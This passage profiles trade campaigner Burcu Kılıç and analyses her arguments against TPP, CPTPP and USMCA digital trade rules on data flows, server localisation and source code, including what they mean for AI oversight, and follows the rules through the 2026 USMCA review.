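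The same interviews suggest how Kılıç's work could have helped. A politician called the leaked intellectual property chapter invaluable for showing what was wrong with the agreement, and an academic said that leaks let people focus on specific provisions. One trade official complained that submissions sometimes predicted harm without showing how the agreement would cause it, but Kılıç's charts did show this. The charts also reached people in the countries concerned. In 2012 the WTO Center, part of Vietnam's chamber of commerce, posted the Vietnamese chart on its website. It is unknown whether the charts changed any negotiator's mind.

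## How did she come to work on digital trade, and what has she argued?

Kılıç moved from medicines to digital trade over several years. Her degree in information technology law and her early work on privacy at Public Citizen had prepared her for the change. The TPP talks covered both medicines and digital trade.

In November 2015 she spoke at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss how to run the internet. She said the session was the forum's first on trade agreements, and joked that someone had called her the "Trade Queen" that week (Internet Governance Forum, *How Trade Agreements Shape the Future of Internet Governance*, 2015).

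Within days of the TPP governments releasing their e-commerce chapter, Kılıç had analysed it with Tamir Israel, a lawyer at an internet policy clinic at the University of Ottawa. They wrote in *Public Citizen-CIPPIC Analysis of the Trans Pacific Partnership e-Commerce Chapter* that its rules would shape the digital economy for years if the countries ratified them. Public Citizen's *TPP Text Reveals Risk for Consumer Privacy Reform* (2015) warned that the chapter could limit what lawmakers did about online privacy.

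She worked on digital trade while in the medicines program. When digital rights groups criticised the secrecy of the talks to renegotiate NAFTA in August 2017, Common Dreams (2017) still listed her as legal counsel for "Access to Medicines, Innovation and Information".

### A compliment from a Mexican negotiator

In December 2016, Mexico's former TPP negotiator, Juan Antonio Dorantes Sánchez, credited Kılıç with some of the agreement's "positive outcomes", according to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, *Trade Agreements and the Internet* (2016). He was denying that governments had negotiated the TPP in secret, and as evidence he said that Kılıç had approached every negotiator in every round with papers and documents. Public Citizen's staff page quotes the remark but wrongly dates it to the 2017 forum.

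David Snead, who spoke for a coalition of internet infrastructure companies, thought this showed the opposite. He said having to wait in a lobby to catch negotiators leaving the lift was the "worst-case scenario". Kılıç said she had spent most of her time at the talks in hotel lobbies, mainly among business lobbyists because few civil society groups could afford to go. When the moderator asked whether she had influenced the result, she said "I don't know" before another speaker cut in.

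The compliment is weak evidence that she influenced the digital rules. Kılıç could comment on the intellectual property chapter because its drafts leaked repeatedly, and she thought it had improved a lot between 2011 and 2015. The e-commerce chapter never leaked, and in another session that week, Internet Governance Forum's *Transpacific Partnership* (2016), she guessed that civil society had not been interested enough in it. She complained that nobody had consulted Public Citizen about the privacy rules, though it was one of the largest consumer groups in the United States.

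She said in both sessions that she was not against trade. She accepted that rules on moving data across borders might have "a legitimate place" in a trade agreement, as long as they did not compromise privacy.

### What she objects to in digital trade rules

Kılıç set out her case most fully in *Digital trade rules* (Kilic 2021), a paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party. She argues that large technology companies use trade agreements to get round domestic regulation. American and European lawmakers were preparing stricter privacy and competition laws, but companies that might lose those debates at home could still seek treaty rules limiting what any government could do. Trade negotiators work behind closed doors, and the rules they agree also bind later governments.

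She singles out three rules in the TPP, all of which remain in the CPTPP. The first requires governments to let companies send data, including personal data, abroad for business. A government may restrict transfers for a legitimate public purpose, but no more than that purpose requires. If a country banned companies from sending health records to places with weak privacy laws, another member could argue that a strict contract with the recipient would protect patients just as well. If a dispute panel agreed, the country would have to change its law or face trade penalties. Kılıç thinks rules like the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, would very probably fail this test.

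At the 2016 forum she supported this view by saying that governments had tried to use similar exceptions in 45 WTO cases and had succeeded once. But governments usually challenge measures they think they can defeat, so an ordinary privacy law may have a better chance than this record suggests. The United Kingdom joined the CPTPP in December 2024 with a privacy law that derives from the GDPR and restricts transfers of personal data abroad. The other members admitted it anyway, although their decision would not bind a future panel.

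The second rule stops governments from making companies use local servers as a condition of doing business. Kılıç argues that it treats reasonable safeguards for financial or personal data the same as protectionist demands. The TPP had a public policy exception, but she points out that later US agreements left it out. Governments can still rely on the USMCA's general exceptions. The third rule covers source code.

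Her paper is less reliable on enforcement. It presents e-commerce disputes as open to investor-state arbitration, in which a company sues a government directly. But under the TPP, an investor could not sue over a breach of the e-commerce chapter itself and would have to show a breach of the investment rules, for example by arguing that a data law had unfairly damaged its investment.

Her account of how the rules spread is stronger. Besides the USMCA, she lists deals such as the Japan-United Kingdom and Australia-Singapore agreements. In *From Digital Empires to Common Ground*, Polanco (2026) likewise finds that the CPTPP largely keeps its American character, particularly on electronic commerce.

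Supporters also took the rules to the WTO. In 2017 its members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate on e-commerce, so more than 70 countries started their own process, and by 2021 there were 86 taking part. The United States wanted data to move freely, the European Union wanted rules that allowed for privacy law, and China wanted rules that allowed for state control. Kılıç thought most of the proposals looked like copies of the CPTPP with small changes.

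She was most worried about developing countries. Many had not yet written digital laws, and their trade officials often knew little about the technology. These countries could give up the right to regulate something before knowing whether they needed to. She would rather see regulators cooperate across borders, promote high standards and help poorer countries build up their own agencies. But she says little about how a small exporter would cope with different rules in every country, which is the problem that supporters want trade agreements to solve.

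### The source code rule and artificial intelligence

Source code is the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do. The TPP barred governments from demanding it as a condition for selling or using another member's software, but only for mass-market products. The USMCA also protects algorithms and covers all software, including programs that run critical infrastructure, according to *USMCA*, an analysis by the consultancy Access Partnership.

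An exception in Article 19.16 of the USMCA allows a regulator or court to demand the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as quoted in The Monitor, a left-leaning Canadian policy magazine. The regulator must protect the code from unauthorised disclosure.

Suppose a Canadian regulator worries that software for ranking job applicants discriminates against older people. If it receives complaints about one American company, it can open an investigation and demand that company's code. But if it required inspection of every hiring algorithm before any employer could use it, access to the code would be a condition of use, which the rule forbids for American and Mexican software. Canada could argue that each check was a "specific inspection". The agreement does not define "specific", but a panel might reject that reading because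 it would leave little of the ban.

The regulator could instead require companies to test their products for bias, or send in invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age. For an AI system that has learned from past hiring decisions, such tests may reveal more than the source code would, because the system's behaviour depends heavily on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. It is unclear whether Article 19.16 covers weights.

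In the 2021 paper, Kılıç argued that secrecy about source code limits public oversight and can reinforce bias and discrimination. In her February 2025 essay for Harvard's Carr Center, she wrote that the USMCA's digital chapter disregards "AI transparency and accountability". She described workplaces where employers record everything workers do and algorithms determine hiring, pay, benefits and conditions, and she called for new rights and privacy protections. She did not discuss the exception for investigations or say what kind of inspection she wanted. Her argument would be stronger if she had, because the rule leaves regulators free to investigate a suspect company and mainly restricts routine checks in advance.

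### The case for the rules

Supporters say the rules protect companies from governments that misuse their power. A government that obtains a foreign company's code could pass it to a local competitor. Access Partnership says the source code rule is clearly aimed at a method of Chinese intellectual property theft. Local storage rules can also force a small company to pay for servers in every country where it has customers.

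*Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts digital trade across North America's borders at more than $250 billion a year. It recommends that the three governments preserve the core of the USMCA's digital trade chapter. The rules give companies some certainty about where they may store data and when they must disclose code, while the exceptions allow governments to act against a particular company.

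Some defenders of the rules also care about civil liberties. Marietje Schaake, then a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told the 2016 forum by video that removing forced data localisation could benefit free speech. She also said that giving in to government demands for source code or encryption keys hurt both rights and business. But Jeremy Malcolm of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the source code rule could stop governments from checking products for security flaws or hidden back doors.

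Public Citizen replies that the industry wants much more than protection from theft. Its *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* accuses companies of using trade agreements to block regulation worldwide. It compares this tactic to President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which threatened to overturn state AI laws in court.

Demands from one of the industry's allies partly support this view. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, wants the USMCA to ban digital services taxes, which some countries charge on the local revenue of large online companies. It objects that the taxes are written to hit only the largest firms. That objection may be fair, but such a tax does not force a company to reveal its code or store its data locally.

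Kılıç addressed the charge of discrimination at a United Nations session on digital trade in December 2023, using the example of an Australian law that pushes Google and Facebook to pay news publishers, a cause close to Minderoo's work. According to Digital Watch's automated summary, *Trade Doublespeak* (2023), she argued that the law targets companies because they dominate the market, whatever their nationality. The distinction is reasonable, but it won't satisfy the US government because most dominant platforms are American.

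The two sides also disagree about how firmly a trade agreement binds a government. At the 2016 forum, Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech, said a country could get out of a bad intellectual property rule if it had the political will. Kılıç noted in her 2021 paper that countries almost always change a policy after losing a WTO case. Leaving an agreement is much easier for the United States than for Canada or Mexico, which depend on American customers.

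### Why the United States dropped its WTO proposals

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support at the WTO for proposed rules on data flows, data location and source code, after promoting such rules for years. In her Carr Center essay, Kılıç linked the decision to President Biden's competition policy. She argued that the administration was trying to limit the power of technology companies at home and could not keep promoting trade rules that protected their business model.

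At the December 2023 session she also linked the withdrawal to AI. According to Digital Watch's summary, she said the rules dated from the TPP talks in 2013 and the announcement came just before Biden's executive order on AI. An administration about to regulate AI had a reason to avoid new limits on its powers, but the timing alone does not show that this was why it acted.

The decision had many critics, including the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University, which wrote that the United States was attacking a digital trade order it had led. Kılıç acknowledged that disapproval was more pronounced than support. She attributed this to the reach of the technology companies, which she said had built a network of think tanks, academics, trade associations and civil society groups that depended on them. She named no critics and traced no funding in her essay, so readers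 cannot tell how many of the objections this explains. Foreign governments that wanted common rules had their own reasons to object.

### Workers, tariffs and Trump's second term

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, Kılıç expected him to revive the digital trade policy of the Obama years. She thought this would please technology companies but do little for the workers he had promised to help. He had just ordered a review of the USMCA's effect on workers, and in the Carr Center essay she urged the administration to include the agreement's digital chapter in it. Trade policy, she wrote, should leave lawmakers and regulators room to decide how to govern relations between technology companies and workers.

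She returned to the agreement in November 2025 in an essay for CIGI. According to a summary in the trade publication PYMNTS, she traced the agreement's digital rules to the 1990s, when NAFTA set the wider framework for trade and the Clinton administration told the internet industry to regulate itself. She argued that the resulting rules often conflict with industrial policy and democratic oversight, and that they entrench surveillance capitalism. She saw the agreement's review, due in July 2026, as a chance to rethink them. The essay appears to be her most recent publication on the subject.

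Two essays from 2025 on the website Bot Populi repeat parts of the Carr Center essay almost word for word and are probably also hers. The first, on the AI summit in Paris that February, argues that the organisers expected poorer countries to do little beyond adopting AI and serving as markets for AI companies. It also predicts that Washington will answer foreign rules on AI safety, privacy or competition with criticism, then tariffs and sanctions.

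The second essay claims that companies no longer need digital trade rules because they can use the threat of tariffs instead. Its main example is Meta, which the European Commission fined €200 million in April 2025. Meta called the fine a "multibillion-dollar tariff", and the White House soon took up its complaint. But the essay also reports speculation that US officials were asking other countries for commitments like those in the USMCA. If so, the companies still saw some value in written rules.

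### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The review did not go as Kılıç had hoped. The USMCA runs for sixteen years from 2020, and the three governments could have extended it at the six-year review. On 1 July 2026 the United States refused, which triggered annual reviews, as Van Dyk (2026) reported in *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*. (CUSMA is the Canadian name for the agreement.) In November the agreement had still not been extended but remained in force until 2036, according to Mendoza (2026) in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*. The digital chapter therefore still applies.

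American pressure on Canada fits the prediction that Washington would punish foreign technology rules. The Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) reported that in March the US trade office listed Canada's plans for a sovereign cloud as a trade barrier for the first time. Such a cloud would keep sensitive data under Canadian control. An industry association whose members include Google and Meta had made a similar complaint four months earlier.

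The annual reviews could still change the source code rule. ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists a side letter on AI source code and model weights as one possibility in its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*. Such a letter could give regulators clearer access to AI systems or extend the ban to weights. As of July 2026, the governments had adopted no such letter, and ICPA had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal for the digital trade chapter.

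At the WTO, the separate group of countries settled on a text in July 2024 that left out the three kinds of rule the United States had stopped supporting. More than a year later, Berggren noted in *Priorities for EU digital trade in a new world order* that the deal had still not taken effect. In March 2026 the full WTO membership failed to renew its 1998 ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Digital Watch (2026) reported that a coalition of countries moved ahead with the smaller deal anyway. Even if that deal takes effect, the rules Kılıç objects to most will bind governments only through the CPTPP, the USMCA and other regional or bilateral agreements.
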